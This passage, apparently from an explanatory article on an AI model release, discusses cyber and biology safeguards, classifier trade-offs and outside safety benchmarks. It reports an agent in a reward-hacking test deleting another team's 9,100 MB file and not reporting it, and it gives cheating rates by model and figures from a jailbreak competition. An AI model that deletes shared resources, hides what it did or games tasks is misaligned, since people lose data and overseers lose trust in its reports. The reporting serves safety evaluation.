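A 1% success rate is less reassuring in a cheap model, since an attacker can afford many failed runs. But repeated runs may keep failing on the same difficult flaws, and an attacker would accomplish much more with a more capable model if they got past its safeguards.

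### Why the cyber safeguards are in between

Haiku 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards are stricter than Haiku 4.5's but somewhat looser than those on Anthropic's other recent models. They allow a wider range of defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's do, but still block penetration testing and other techniques that attackers are more likely to use.

This order matches the models' abilities. Haiku 5.5 is better than Haiku 4.5 at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, so there is more to block. It is much weaker than Sonnet 5.5, so an attacker gains less if the safeguards miss a harmful request.

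Strict safeguards also block some legitimate work, because classifiers can't perfectly separate attack from defense. If Anthropic sets a classifier to catch more attacks, it will also block more harmless work. Anthropic accepted that trade-off for its strongest models. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, and acknowledges that the classifiers will block some benign or borderline uses as a result. On Opus 5.5, it temporarily widened the margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

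With a model that completes 3.3% of multi-stage challenges, the same margin would inconvenience defenders and prevent little harm.

The classifier can block a request that Haiku 5.5 might otherwise answer, such as one for help with an authorized penetration test. In that case, rewording the system prompt to make the model more cooperative may achieve nothing.

### Verified access

Security professionals who qualify can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for reduced restrictions. A company that tests its clients' networks, for instance, could ask for access to work that the standard safeguards block. Verification doesn't make the model more capable, so a verified tester would probably still choose Opus 5.5 for difficult jobs.

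Direct access to Mythos, by contrast, always requires vetting, through what Anthropic calls trusted access programs.

### Biology safeguards

Anthropic sorts its models' chemical and biological risk into levels. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

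Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under an older system of AI Safety Levels. It judged that the model posed only limited risks in the production of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and assigned it level 2. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were under the more restrictive level 3.

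That judgment doesn't automatically apply to Haiku 5.5. Without tools, the model scored more than four times as high as Haiku 4.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, where many of the questions are scientific. A gain that large calls for a new assessment, although general scientific knowledge isn't the same as the ability to help make a weapon. Pogorelec gives no CB level for Haiku 5.5 and describes no biology classifiers for it. The decline in weapons conversations without a system prompt reflects the model's own behavior, and blocking classifiers could offset it in practice.

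### Outside assessments

Most public safety data on AI models comes from the companies that make them. On December 1, 2026, the startup Gray Swan launched an alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It does have a link to Anthropic, which used one of Gray Swan's benchmarks in its own tests of Haiku 5.5.

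The tracker's test of reward hacking is the most relevant to agents. It puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

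The results for Anthropic's larger models were good. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. It is tempting to assume that Haiku 5.5 would do about as well, but models from one company can differ enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
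| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI's two models cheated at almost the same rate, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, a low-cost competitor to Haiku 5.5, cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Haiku 5.5's cheating rate therefore has to be measured separately.

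Small-scale cheating may also be a sign of something worse. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes that argument from the launch. InternetUA mentions supporting Anthropic research from August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to develop more serious forms of misaligned behavior.

Gray Swan's public competitions show how attackers behave when they have time and a reason to continue. In one held from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safety rules of various models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded, and they did so 157,308 times, an average of 133 each. Someone who finds a method that works can reuse it, so a low average failure rate in testing can still lead to many failures in a service with millions of requests.
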